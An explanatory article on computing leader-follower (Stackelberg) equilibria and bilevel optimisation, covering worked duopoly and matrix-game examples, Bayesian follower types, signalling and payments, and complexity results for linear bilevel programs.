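# Computing leader-follower (Stackelberg) equilibria when the leader's or the follower's problem is non-linear

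## What is a leader-follower equilibrium, and what does it mean to compute one?

In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, one decision maker, the leader, moves first and cannot take the move back. Another, the follower, sees the move and then does whatever is best for itself. For example, a road authority sets tolls, and drivers then pick their cheapest routes. Similarly, a police force decides which buildings to guard, and an attacker observes this before choosing a target. To evaluate a decision, the leader has to work out how the follower would respond, which is itself an optimisation problem.

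The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the game in 1934 as a variation on Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of two competing firms. Cournot's firms are equals, whereas Stackelberg supposed that the bigger firm knows the smaller one's decision problem and can anticipate its reaction (Salas 2024, *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*). Optimisation researchers took up the structure in the 1970s. *A Gentle and Incomplete Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Schmidt and Beck 2021) traces the modern formulation to a 1973 paper by Bracken and McGill on the cheapest mix of weapons for a military purpose. The field is now called bilevel programming, where "programming" is the old word for optimisation and the two levels are the leader's problem (upper) and the follower's (lower). *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha 2025) includes applications in fertiliser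 policy, border security and the tuning of machine-learning settings.

### The game as an optimisation problem

The leader chooses x and the follower chooses y, each of which may be a single number or a long list of numbers. The leader wants to minimise F(x, y) and the follower wants to minimise f(x, y). Maximising profit fits this form because it is the same as minimising negative profit. The follower takes x as given and chooses y subject to its own constraints, g(x, y) ≤ 0. The best-response set, S(x), contains every decision that is globally optimal for the follower at x. The follower's optimal value, v(x), is the smallest value of f it can reach at x.

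The leader's problem is then the following bilevel program:

minimise F(x, y) over x and y, subject to G(x, y) ≤ 0 and y ∈ S(x).

Without the condition y ∈ S(x), this would be an ordinary optimisation problem. One can replace that condition with the inequalities g(x, y) ≤ 0 and f(x, y) ≤ v(x), but finding v at even one x means solving the follower's problem there. A constraint in G that involves y is called a coupling constraint. The leader must satisfy it, but whether it holds depends on the follower's choice, and the follower ignores it.

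When the follower has exactly one best response y(x) to every x, the leader can substitute it into F to get a function of x only, φ(x) = F(x, y(x)), which is the leader's objective after response. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a decision x that minimises φ, together with the follower's response to it. The function φ is easy to confuse with v, the follower's optimal value, because Schmidt and Beck, like Pujara and Sinha, use the letter φ for the latter. Other authors call the leader's function the hyper-objective.

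If the follower is indifferent between several responses, the leader's result depends on which one it picks, so the problem as stated so far is incomplete. Schmidt's lecture course *A Gentle and Incomplete Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2026) gives a small example. The leader minimises x² + y, and the follower minimises −xy with y between 0 and 1. The follower chooses y = 0 when x is negative and y = 1 when x is positive. At x = 0 every y in the range is equally good for the follower, so the leader's objective value can be anything from 0 to 1.

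There are two standard ways to settle this. In the optimistic version, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so φ(0) = 0 and the leader's best decision is x = 0. In the pessimistic version, the follower breaks ties against the leader, so φ(0) = 1 and the problem may have no solution. Most work adopts the optimistic version, partly for convenience, because the bilevel program above already minimises over x and y together, which lets the leader pick its favourite member of S(x). A cautious leader with no reason to expect cooperation would want the pessimistic version, which has attracted much less attention, according to *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026).

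### Stackelberg's duopoly

Two firms make the same product at no cost. If the leader produces x and the follower produces y, each unit sells for 12 − x − y. The leader earns (12 − x − y)x and the follower earns (12 − x − y)y.

The calculation starts with the follower. For fixed x, its profit is a downward-opening parabola in y with slope 12 − x − 2y. Its only best response is therefore y = (12 − x)/2, where the slope is zero (if x is above 12, it produces nothing). Substituting this response into the price gives (12 − x)/2, so the leader's profit is 6x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 6. The follower then produces 3, the price is 3, and the profits are 18 for the leader and 9 for the follower. In the minimising convention, φ(x) = x²/2 − 6x and v(x) = −(12 − x)²/4, so φ(6) = −18 and v(6) = −9.

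Suppose instead that both firms choose at the same time, as in Cournot's model. Each output must then be the best response to the other, so x = (12 − y)/2 and y = (12 − x)/2. The only solution is x = y = 4, which gives a price of 4 and a profit of 16 for each firm. The leader thus gains 2 from moving first and the follower loses 7. Salas solves the general case, with a price of p₀ − αq for total output q and a unit cost c, and the profits are in the same proportions for any values of p₀, α and c. The leader earns (p₀ − c)²/(8α) and the follower earns (p₀ − c)²/(16α), whereas each would earn (p₀ − c)²/(9α) if they chose at the same time.

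The leader's advantage comes from commitment, not speed. Against a follower that produces 3, the leader's most profitable output would be 4.5, with a profit of 20.25. But if the leader could later cut its output to 4.5, the follower would foresee this and produce more than 3, and both firms would end up producing 4 again. The leader's decision in a Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore usually not a best response to the follower's, whereas in a Nash equilibrium every player's decision is a best response to the others'.

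Both profits in this duopoly are quadratic, yet two derivatives were enough to solve it, so non-linearity alone does not make a game hard to solve. The duopoly is easy because the follower has one best response to every x, a short formula gives that response, and substituting it into the leader's objective gives a function φ with a single local minimum. In Schmidt's example, by contrast, the follower's problem is linear in y, but φ still jumps at x = 0.

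### Bowls, plains and hills

Much depends on the shape of the two players' problems. If a player's objective is pictured as the height of the ground and the constraints as fences, the player's aim is to find the lowest point inside the fences.

In a linear problem, the objective and constraints are linear, and if there is a minimum, there is one at a corner of the feasible region. In a convex problem, the objective is shaped like a bowl, possibly with a flat bottom, and the straight line between any two feasible points stays inside the feasible region. Any local minimum, a point with no lower feasible point nearby, is therefore a global minimum, though other points may be equally low. A strongly convex objective curves upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere, so its minimum is unique. The duopoly follower's objective is strongly convex because its second derivative in y is always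 2.

A non-convex problem can have local optima that are not global. For example, y⁴ − 2y² + y/2, minimized without constraints, has a local minimum near y = −1.06 with value −1.51, another near y = 0.93 with value −0.52, and a local maximum between them near y = 0.13. Both minima are local optima, meaning that no nearby point is lower, but only the left one is the global optimum. All three points are stationary, meaning that the slope there is zero or, in numerical work, smaller in magnitude than some small tolerance ε. A method that starts at y = 1 and moves steadily downhill stops near y = 0.93, and the function's behavior around that point doesn't reveal that a lower minimum exists elsewhere.

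A good local optimum is often usable in an ordinary optimization problem, but in a bilevel program a local optimum of the follower's problem that is not global is infeasible, because S(x) contains only global optima. If this were the follower's objective and a solver returned y = 0.93, that point would violate the condition y ∈ S(x), and the leader's objective value would be computed from a response the follower would never make.

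### P, NP and the level above

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the computation needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, n. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can answer in time bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a yes-answer in polynomial time, given the right evidence. One example is whether some selection from a list of items fits a weight limit and is worth at least a given sum. Finding such a selection may be hard, but checking one only requires adding up its weights and values. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for all of them. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, although whether P equals NP remains open.

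An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Until recently many people also took NP-hardness to suggest fully exponential running time, in line with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the running time for 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of satisfying a logical formula, must grow like 2^(cn) in the number of variables n, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. NP-hardness therefore no longer suggests fully exponential time, but the refutation has no practical effect for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than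 2^131071 variables and clauses, and Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the same blog, that no version of it will ever beat the SAT solvers already in use.

Leader-follower problems can be harder than anything in NP. They have the form "is there an x such that for every y ...", and the class of questions with this form is Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Brotcorne, Buchheim and den Hertog, in the motivation for a seminar at the Dagstuhl computer science centre, give taxes as an example: is there a way of setting them that works out well for all possible behaviours? In a bilevel program the "for every" is inside the condition y ∈ S(x), which means that no other response z gives the follower a lower f. Checking a proposed pair (x, y) therefore requires ruling out every z. If the follower's problem is a linear program, a short certificate is enough to do this, and the question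 is back in NP. If the follower's problem is NP-hard, no short certificate is known in general. Any problem in NP can be written as an integer program of reasonable size and given to a solver, but a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem has no such formulation unless the two classes coincide, which hardly anyone expects.

### Four meanings of "computing"

Papers that promise to compute a Stackelberg equilibrium promise quite different things.

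The most demanding goal is an exact global optimum, meaning an x that minimises φ over all the leader's possible decisions, together with the follower's exact response. The duopoly calculation found one. This is a realistic goal when the problems are linear, because the answer is then a list of fractions. With non-linear functions, the optimal decision may be an irrational number, which no computer can write out in full in digits.

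The usual substitute is a value within a tolerance, meaning an x for which φ(x) exceeds the global minimum by at most ε. This is still a global guarantee, and for most purposes as good as the exact answer. But a small tolerance on the follower's problem can cause a large error in the leader's. Suppose that in Schmidt's example the leader must choose x of at least 0.001. The follower's true response is y = 1, and the leader's cost is just above 1. But y = 0 costs the follower only 0.001 more than its optimum, so a solver that accepts follower responses within 0.001 of optimal can return y = 0 and a leader's cost of almost zero, which is about 1 too low.

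A local optimum is an x that no nearby x improves on. People often settle for one in ordinary non-linear problems, but in bilevel programming even a local optimum can be too hard to compute. According to Schmidt's history of the field, Vicente and co-authors showed in 1994 that checking whether a given point is locally optimal is strongly NP-hard (NP-hard even when all the numbers in the input are small). This holds even when both players' problems are linear.

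The weakest of the four is a stationary point, where the gradient of φ is zero or smaller than ε. Papers on large machine-learning problems often give this guarantee. It would be enough in the duopoly, because φ is convex there and its only stationary point is the global optimum. In general φ is not convex, even if F, f and all the constraints are; *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) describes the general bilevel problem as non-convex and potentially very difficult even then. A stationary point may therefore be a poor local optimum, or not an optimum at all. The definition also requires φ to have a gradient. If the follower's problem is convex but not strongly convex, φ may be discontinuous, and according to *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) finding a stationary point can be intractable even where φ is differentiable.

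## Why is the computation easy in small finite games?

In a finite game, each player picks from a list of actions, and a table gives both players' payoffs for every pair of choices. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that the leader's best commitment in such a game can be found by solving only a few linear programs, which computers can do in polynomial time. Von Stengel and Zamir analysed the same games with similar ideas in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010).

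Payoffs here are gains, as is usual in game theory, so both players maximise. The leader commits to a mix, which is a probability for each of its actions. The follower learns these probabilities but not which action the leader will draw. For example, an attacker who watches a building for weeks knows how often a guard is there, but not whether one will be there tonight.

### One linear program per follower action

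Suppose the leader has m actions and the follower has n. When the leader plays action i and the follower plays action j, the leader gets aᵢⱼ and the follower gets bᵢⱼ. The leader's decision x is a list of probabilities x₁, …, xₘ, one for each action. Since the follower faces a fixed x, one of its n actions is always a best response, so it never needs to randomise.

The method takes the follower's actions one at a time. For action j, it finds the mix that is best for the leader among all mixes to which j is a best response:

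maximise Σᵢ xᵢaᵢⱼ over x, subject to Σᵢ xᵢbᵢⱼ ≥ Σᵢ xᵢbᵢₖ for every other follower action k, with x₁ + … + xₘ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

The program for a strictly dominated follower action has no solution, because no leader mix makes that action a best response. At least one program has a solution, and the leader picks the mix with the highest value across all the programs. No commitment does better, because every mix has some best response j and is therefore feasible in program j.

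*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) illustrates the method with a game in which each player has two actions. The leader chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move at the same time, the leader plays U, which gives it 1 more than D in either column. The follower's best response is L, so the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to a single action, it should choose D, because the follower then prefers R and the leader gets 2.

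Now let the leader play U with probability p. The follower expects p from L and 1 − p from R.

- The program for L maximises p subject to p ≥ 1 − p. The best choice is p = 1, worth 1.
- The program for R maximises 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p subject to 1 − p ≥ p. The best choice is p = 0.5, worth 2.5.

The leader keeps the second. The mixes (0.49, 0.51) and (0.499, 0.501) are worth 2.49 and 2.499, and the follower strictly prefers R in both cases. At (0.5, 0.5) the follower is indifferent, so the leader gets 2.5 only in the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version the leader would get only 0.5 at that point and would have no best commitment, because other mixes get arbitrarily close to 2.5 without reaching it. The difference matters little in practice here, since a leader who plays (0.49, 0.51) loses only 0.01 and can be sure the follower plays R.

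### Two features that make it work

Even in this small game, the leader's payoff after the follower responds is discontinuous. It rises as 2 + p until p = 0.5, drops there from 2.5 to 0.5, and then rises again to 1. The method still works because the payoff jumps only where the follower switches from one action to another.

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala) represents the leader's mixes as points in a triangle (for three actions) or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The follower's preferences divide this shape into at most n regions with flat sides. In the paper's three-by-three example, the best mixes in the three regions are worth 2, 2/3 and 1 to the leader, so the optimal mix is the one worth 2, (0.5, 0.5, 0). A region can have a great many corners. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini,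 Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number by the binomial coefficient (n+m choose m). Linear programming finds the best corner without checking them all.

Two features make the computation easy. Once the follower's action is fixed, both payoffs are linear in x, so each region has flat sides and the leader's payoff has no peaks inside it. The follower also has few enough actions to check one by one. Stackelberg's duopoly has neither feature, since its profits are quadratic and the follower can choose any quantity. The leader's decision x need not be a list of probabilities. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* that their analysis by regions carries over to any closed, bounded and convex set of leader decisions, as long as payoffs stay linear in x.

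Commitment makes an equilibrium easier to compute as well as more profitable for the leader. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given as a table is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in a class where a solution always exists but no fast general way to find it is known. Finding the Nash equilibrium that is best for one player is NP-hard. Computing a Stackelberg equilibrium avoids both difficulties because the leader's strategy does not have to be a best response to the follower's. The problem is still no easier than linear programming, as Letchford and colleagues explain, because in a zero-sum game the leader's best mixed strategy is the minimax strategy, and computing that is equivalent to linear programming in general.

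### Merging the programs into one

Conitzer and Korzhyk replace the n programs with a single one. Its variables are pᵢⱼ, one for each cell of the table, and they add up to 1. The program is:

maximise Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ pᵢⱼbᵢⱼ ≥ Σᵢ pᵢⱼbᵢₖ for every pair of follower actions j and k.

In the two-by-two game this means maximising p(U,L) + 3p(U,R) + 2p(D,R), subject to p(U,L) ≥ p(D,L) and p(D,R) ≥ p(U,R). Each unit of probability adds at most 1 to the leader's payoff in column L and at most 2.5 in column R. The best solution therefore puts all the probability in column R, split equally between U and D, the same answer as before. The general proof uses the same argument. If a solution uses several columns, all the probability can be moved to the column that gives the leader the highest payoff per unit, keeping the proportions within that column. This satisfies every constraint and does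 not lower the leader's payoff. When only one column is used, the single program is identical to the old program for that column.

In the game, pᵢⱼ is the probability that the leader draws cell (i, j), plays i itself and privately recommends j to the follower. The constraints ensure that a follower who is told j, and updates its beliefs about i, can't gain by playing anything else. Conitzer and Korzhyk call this commitment to a correlated strategy. In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a neutral mediator draws the cell and both players must want to follow their recommendations. The leader's program drops the conditions on the leader and maximises the leader's payoff. Dropping constraints can't lower a maximum, which proves von Stengel and Zamir's main result, that the leader gets at least as much from commitment as from any correlated equilibrium, and so from any Nash equilibrium.

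With one follower, there is always an optimal solution in which the recommendation never changes and so carries no information. Conitzer and Korzhyk compared the two methods on random games with 50 actions per player, and the single program was still generally much faster, except on zero-sum games. It scaled badly in preliminary runs on larger games, probably because it needs more memory.

### Several types of follower

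The method stops working when the leader does not know which follower it faces. In a Bayesian game, the follower has one of several types, each with its own payoffs, and the leader knows only how likely each type is. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Xu, Freeman and colleagues) gives the example of a firm that wants to keep a start-up out of its market. The start-up makes product 1 with probability 0.55 and product 2 with probability 0.45. The firm has one research team, which it can assign to either product or send on vacation, and it earns 1 if the start-up stays out and 0 otherwise. The first type stays out if the team works on product 1 with probability at least 2/3, and the second if the team works on product 2 with probability at least 1/2. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so the firm can deter only one type. It does best by deterring the first, for an expected payoff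 of 0.55.

To solve such a game with linear programs, one has to guess an action for every type at once. With 10 actions and 20 types there are 10²⁰ combinations, but many of them are not the types' best responses to any mix of the leader's actions. Personnat and colleagues bound the number that remain by a polynomial in the numbers of types and follower actions, as long as the number of leader actions is fixed. When the number of leader actions is not fixed, the problem is NP-hard, as Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006. The difficulty comes from mixing, because a leader restricted to single actions can try each one and look up every type's response.

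Approximation does not help much. Letchford and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader a fraction 1/τ^(1−ε) of the optimum with τ types, for any fixed ε above zero, even when the follower has only two actions. Their proof encodes the problem of finding a graph's largest set of vertices with no two joined by an edge. Each vertex becomes a type, and an edge between two types means that the leader cannot induce both to do what it wants, as with the two start-ups.

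The leader can come close to this limit by picking a type uniformly at random, then computing and playing the best mix against that type alone. With probability 1/τ the guess is right, and the leader does at least as well as with the optimal mix. The proof assumes non-negative payoffs, so a wrong guess still gives the leader at least zero, and its expected payoff is at least 1/τ of the optimum. If the leader has no probabilities for the types and wants the best worst case, even a 1/τ guarantee is NP-hard to achieve, because it is NP-hard to tell games in which the leader can secure 1 from games in which it can secure only 0.

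People still solve such games in practice. Praveen Paruchuri and co-authors wrote the Bayesian problem as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, but it became the basis of ARMOR, the system that Los Angeles International Airport used to randomise its checkpoints and canine patrols.

### Three or more players

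With two followers, the followers play a game against each other after the leader commits. If they play the Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader, computing the leader's payoff is NP-hard. If they instead commit in turn, the second player before the third, finding the leader's best mixed strategy is also NP-hard.

Recommendations do help. Conitzer and Korzhyk extend their single program to any number of players by giving each follower its own constraints, and the program stays linear. Their example has a wildlife refuge manager, a lion and a photographer. The manager goes to A or B. The lion can go to either place or hide, and wants only to avoid people. The photographer wants to be where the lion is, but would rather stay at home than miss it. The manager gets 2 for being in the same place as the lion, 1 if the lion is at the other location, and 0 if it hides.

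The manager's best plan is to flip a coin between A and B, tell the lion to go to the other place and tell the photographer to stay at home. The lion is safe, the photographer has a 50% chance of guessing right, and the manager always gets 1. Without private recommendations the manager can get at most 1/2, because the lion hides if the manager's location is uncertain, and if it is certain, the photographer goes after the lion whenever it comes out more than half the time.

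The running time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 10¹⁰ outcomes. Treating each follower type as a separate player therefore does not give an efficient algorithm for the Bayesian problem.

### Signals and payments

Xu and colleagues solve the Bayesian problem with signals differently. The leader commits to one mix for all types and to a rule for sending each type a signal, which recommends an action and depends on the action the leader has drawn. This gives a linear program of polynomial size, with one variable for each combination of type, leader action and recommended action. For each type, summing the variables over the recommendations must give the same mix.

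In the start-up example, the firm assigns the team to each product with probability 1/2. It tells the second type nothing, which is enough to keep it out. It tells the first type to stay out whenever the team is on product 1, and half the time when it is on product 2. A first-type start-up that hears this message puts the chance of facing the team at 2/3 and stays out, which happens 3/4 of the time. The firm's payoff is 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 = 0.8625. (Xu and colleagues print 0.875, which is the value for equally likely types.)

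This requires the firm to know the type when it sends the signal, or at least to reach each type through a separate channel, such as notices at different railway stations. If the firm has to ask for the type, the second type would claim to be the first to get the more informative message. Adding constraints that remove the incentive to lie keeps the problem a linear program but lowers the leader's payoff, to about 0.78 here under the paper's truthful policy. If every type has to receive the same signal, the leader gains nothing from signalling.

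The table must also be small enough to write down. In a security game, a defender who protects 10 of 100 targets has about 17 trillion actions. With one attacker type, the defender can often work with the probability of covering each target instead, which takes only 100 numbers. With several types, Conitzer (2026) reports in *Open problem* that finding the best mix is NP-hard even in simple versions of the game. He and his colleagues have an algorithm for the Nash equilibrium that seems fast, though they have no proof that it always runs in polynomial time. The Nash equilibrium therefore appears to be easier to compute here, the reverse of the usual order. Xu and colleagues prove that the general case stays NP-hard with signals, even if no attacker type cares about more than four targets. They also find an efficient method for when each type has a single target of its own and the option of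 not attacking, as with fare dodgers who each start from one station.

The leader can also influence the follower with payments. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) let the leader commit both to a mix and to paying the follower if a particular outcome occurs. In their example, the leader chooses Top or Bottom and the follower chooses Left, Middle or Right. The rows below are the follower's actions, and the leader's payoff again comes first.

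| Follower plays | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The leader gains only from (Bottom, Left). If the leader randomizes but offers no payments, the follower prefers Right to Left whenever Bottom has positive probability. If the leader offers payments but doesn't randomize, it must pay 2 to draw the follower away from Middle, which uses up its whole gain. But if the leader plays Top with probability 1/3 and promises to pay 1 for (Bottom, Left), the follower is indifferent between all three actions, and the leader gets 1/3 in expectation.

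With two players and one follower type, the computation still takes one linear program per follower action, with one extra variable for the expected payment. With three players, the problem is NP-hard if the followers respond with a Nash equilibrium, even when the leader has only one action. If the leader can also send private recommendations, one linear program is enough for any number of players.

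When the follower can have different types, however, the problem with payments is hard whether or not the leader can send signals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that it includes the problem of a shop setting prices for a customer who wants one item and whose valuations are uncertain. The leader needs only one action for this, so there is nothing to signal. Their hardness result assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP in time 2^(n^δ) for arbitrarily small δ. This assumption is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and an algorithm that is faster than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 would not be enough to refute it.

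## Is it still easy when both problems are linear programs?

No, finding the leader's best decision is NP-hard when both problems are linear programs, even if the leader chooses only a single number. Linear leader-follower games are easy only when the follower has few actions, as in small finite games.

In a linear bilevel program, the leader minimises c·x + d·y subject to Ax + By ≥ a, and the follower minimises q·y subject to Tx + Wy ≥ h. Here c·x is short for c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …, and each row of Ax + By ≥ a is one linear inequality. The follower's costs q are fixed numbers. Salas warns that an objective such as −xy, the follower's in Schmidt's example, does not fit this form, although it is linear in y. The leader can therefore affect the follower only by changing the follower's constraints. In a finite game, by contrast, the leader's mixed strategy changes the follower's payoffs but not its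 list of actions.

### Too many corners

In a finite game, the follower's actions are the corners of its set of mixed strategies, and it is practical to solve one linear program for each. Applying the same approach to a linear bilevel program requires one linear program for each corner that might be the follower's response, but a few inequalities can describe a region with a huge number of corners. If the follower has 50 variables, each between 0 and 1, then 100 inequalities describe a region with 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵. A computer that solved a million linear programs per second would need more than 35 years to solve them all.

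Linear programming can find the best of very many corners, but only for one objective. In a bilevel program, the follower picks a corner using its own objective, and the leader wants the x that gives the best result under the leader's objective once the follower has responded. Each corner is the follower's response over a different region of x, and nobody knows a general way to tell which region holds the best x without searching through the regions.

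### A yes-or-no choice inside a linear program

A small construction shows that this search can be as hard as any problem in NP. The follower maximises y subject to y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x, so it responds with the smaller of x and 1 − x. If the leader requires y = 0, then x must be 0 or 1. An ordinary linear program cannot express this restriction, because its feasible region has no gaps.

Suppose the leader is packing a bag that holds 5 kg. Three items weigh 2, 3 and 4 kg and are worth 4, 4 and 6. A linear program can take fractions of items, and its best solution is the first item plus three quarters of the third, worth 8.5. Let xᵢ be the fraction of item i that the leader packs. Now suppose the follower chooses one variable yᵢ per item to maximise their sum, subject to yᵢ ≤ xᵢ and yᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ, and the leader requires every yᵢ to be 0. At x₃ = 3/4 the follower chooses y₃ = 1/4, which violates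 that requirement. The leader must therefore take each item whole or leave it, and the best choice is the first two items, worth 8. The same construction works for any problem with yes-or-no variables and linear constraints, so a polynomial-time algorithm for linear bilevel programs would give one for everything in NP.

The requirement y = 0 is a coupling constraint, but the construction also works without one. Buchheim (2026) notes in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* that the leader can keep each x between 0 and 1 and penalize y in its own objective. In the bag example, a penalty of 3 per unit of y is enough, because taking three quarters of the third item gains the leader 0.5 but incurs a penalty of 0.75.

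The penalised version also shows where the difficulty comes from. As x goes from 0 to 1, the follower's response rises to 1/2 and falls back to 0, so a leader who wants y to be small has a minimum at each end. With n such variables there are 2ⁿ minima. In a zero-sum finite game, the most the follower can gain is the largest of several linear functions of the leader's mix. This maximum is convex, so the leader can minimise it with one linear program. When x shifts the follower's constraints instead, the most the follower can gain is concave in x, and the game becomes hard even between direct opponents.

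### From NP-hard to NP-complete

Jeroslow proved in 1985 that linear bilevel programs are NP-hard. Ben-Ayed and Blair gave another proof in 1990, based on the knapsack problem, of which the bag is an example. Hansen, Jaumard and Savard proved strong NP-hardness in 1992. According to *On Coupling Constraints in Linear Bilevel Optimization* (Henke, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024), the 1992 proof covers even games in which the players' interests are opposed and the leader has no coupling constraints.

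These results leave open whether the problem is harder than NP, as bilevel programs in general are. In 1998 Deng wrote that, in a slightly weaker sense, it was not, but cited only an unpublished, untitled manuscript. Buchheim published the first full proof in 2023. The proof must show that every yes-answer has a short piece of evidence. The natural candidate is the pair (x, y), but it is not obvious that some suitable pair has few enough digits.

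Buchheim instead uses an optimal basis, in effect a list of the follower's constraints that hold with equality at a corner. Whether a corner is optimal depends on the follower's costs and on the slopes of the constraints that meet there. The leader's decision shifts the constraints but doesn't change these costs or slopes, so the same basis stays optimal for every x at which its corner is feasible, and the follower's optimal value v(x) is linear in x over that range. Given the basis, one linear program in x and y is enough to check the rest. For the bag, the basis lists which of the two constraints limits each yᵢ, the same information as the selection of items.

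The basis fixes the follower's optimal value but not its response, because the response that suits the leader may not be a corner. In one of Buchheim's examples, the follower is indifferent between all values of y from 0 to 2, but the leader requires y = 1, which is not a corner. The pessimistic version is also in NP, but the evidence then includes another basis for the leader's worst outcome and two more for each coupling constraint. *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (Poss, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) gives a second proof that linear bilevel optimisation is in NP. The proof uses the connection to robust optimisation, where a decision has to work for every possible value of some uncertain data.

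Linear bilevel programs are therefore NP-complete, meaning that they are in NP and at least as hard as any other problem in NP. As a practical consequence, a single mixed-integer program of reasonable size can replace the two-level problem, given suitable constants. Buchheim shows how to compute these constants in polynomial time.

### One leader variable is enough

Linear bilevel programs remain NP-complete even when the leader chooses only one number between 0 and 1 and has no constraints of its own. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) proves this, and shows that it holds even if every follower variable also lies between 0 and 1 and the leader's variable appears in only one of the follower's constraints. Ketkov and Prokopyev independently proved the main part of this result. By contrast, for the related problem of setting tolls on a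 network, Bui, Carvalho and Neto found a polynomial-time method for any fixed number of tolls.

The proof packs n yes-or-no choices into the digits of x. Write x in base 3, with the digit 2 for yes and 0 for no. The choices yes, no, yes become 0.202 in base 3, which is 2/3 + 0/9 + 2/27 = 20/27. The follower's problem is built so that its best response reads these digits one at a time. Let u be the number it has still to read, starting with u = x. The follower sets w = 0 if u is below 1/3, w = 1 if u is above 2/3, and w = 3u − 1 in between. It then carries 3u − 2w to the next step, which removes the first digit and moves the others up one place. For x = 20/27 the steps are:

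- u = 20/27 gives w = 1 and leaves 2/9.
- u = 2/9 gives w = 0 and leaves 2/3.
- u = 2/3 gives w = 1.

A linear program can do this because w equals 2(s − t), where s is the larger of 0 and (3u − 1)/2 and t is the larger of 0 and (3u − 2)/2. Linear constraints keep s and t from falling below these values, and a follower who minimises s and t chooses exactly these values. The follower must give earlier digits strict priority, because choosing too large an s for the first digit would carry a smaller number forward and allow smaller values of s and t for the later digits. The follower's objective therefore gives each digit a much larger weight than the next. Sugishita and Carvalho prove that one set of weights works for every x, and that the weights are short enough to write down.

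Base 3 is needed because the follower's response changes continuously with x, so w cannot jump from 0 to 1. In base 3, w can rise gradually over the numbers that contain the digit 1. Base 2 has no such gap between its two digit values. The leader avoids the gap by requiring each w to be at least 1/2 away from 1/2, or by using a penalty in its objective instead.

The remaining follower variables evaluate a logical formula, such as "(w₁ or w₂) and w₃". The constraints p ≥ w₁, p ≥ w₂ and p ≤ w₁ + w₂ make p the value of the part in brackets, and z ≤ p, z ≤ w₃ and z ≥ p + w₃ − 1 make z the value of the whole formula. The leader maximises z, and x = 20/27 gives z = 1. In general, the leader can reach 1 if some combination of values for the wᵢ satisfies the formula, and otherwise gets 0. Even roughly approximating the optimal value is therefore NP-hard.

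The result concerns exact computation. Each logical variable takes up about 1.6 binary digits of x, so the standard arithmetic of most solvers, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, can encode only about 33 variables. The result therefore does not show that the one-variable problems people meet in practice are hard.

Sugishita and Carvalho also prove NP-completeness when the leader's single decision is a price in the follower's objective, even if the price applies to only one follower variable. In a finite game, the leader likewise affects the follower's problem only through the follower's payoffs. Finite games are therefore easy because the follower has a short list of actions, not because of where x enters the follower's problem.

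A local optimum is much easier to find in the one-variable class without coupling constraints. The leader's objective after the follower's response, φ(x), is continuous and piecewise linear in this class. The algorithm first checks whether either end of the interval is a local minimum. If not, φ falls as x moves inwards from both ends, so there is a local minimum inside. The algorithm then checks the slopes at the midpoint, keeps a half that must contain a local minimum, and repeats. It can stop after polynomially many steps, because the kinks of φ are at fractions of limited length and a small enough interval contains only one of them. Checking whether a given point is a local optimum is also easy in this class, although it is strongly NP-hard for linear bilevel programs in general. Checking whether a point is a global optimum remains intractable even here, unless P = NP.

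### Restrictions that help

Restricting the follower's problem makes the equilibrium easier to compute in cases where restricting the leader's problem does not. The table is based on a summary in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2026) and covers the problem of deciding whether the leader can reach a given objective value.

| Restriction | Both players choose real numbers | Both players choose whole numbers |
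|---|---|---|
| None | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Fixed number of leader variables | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Fixed number of follower variables | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Fixed number of follower constraints | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Fixed total number of variables | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

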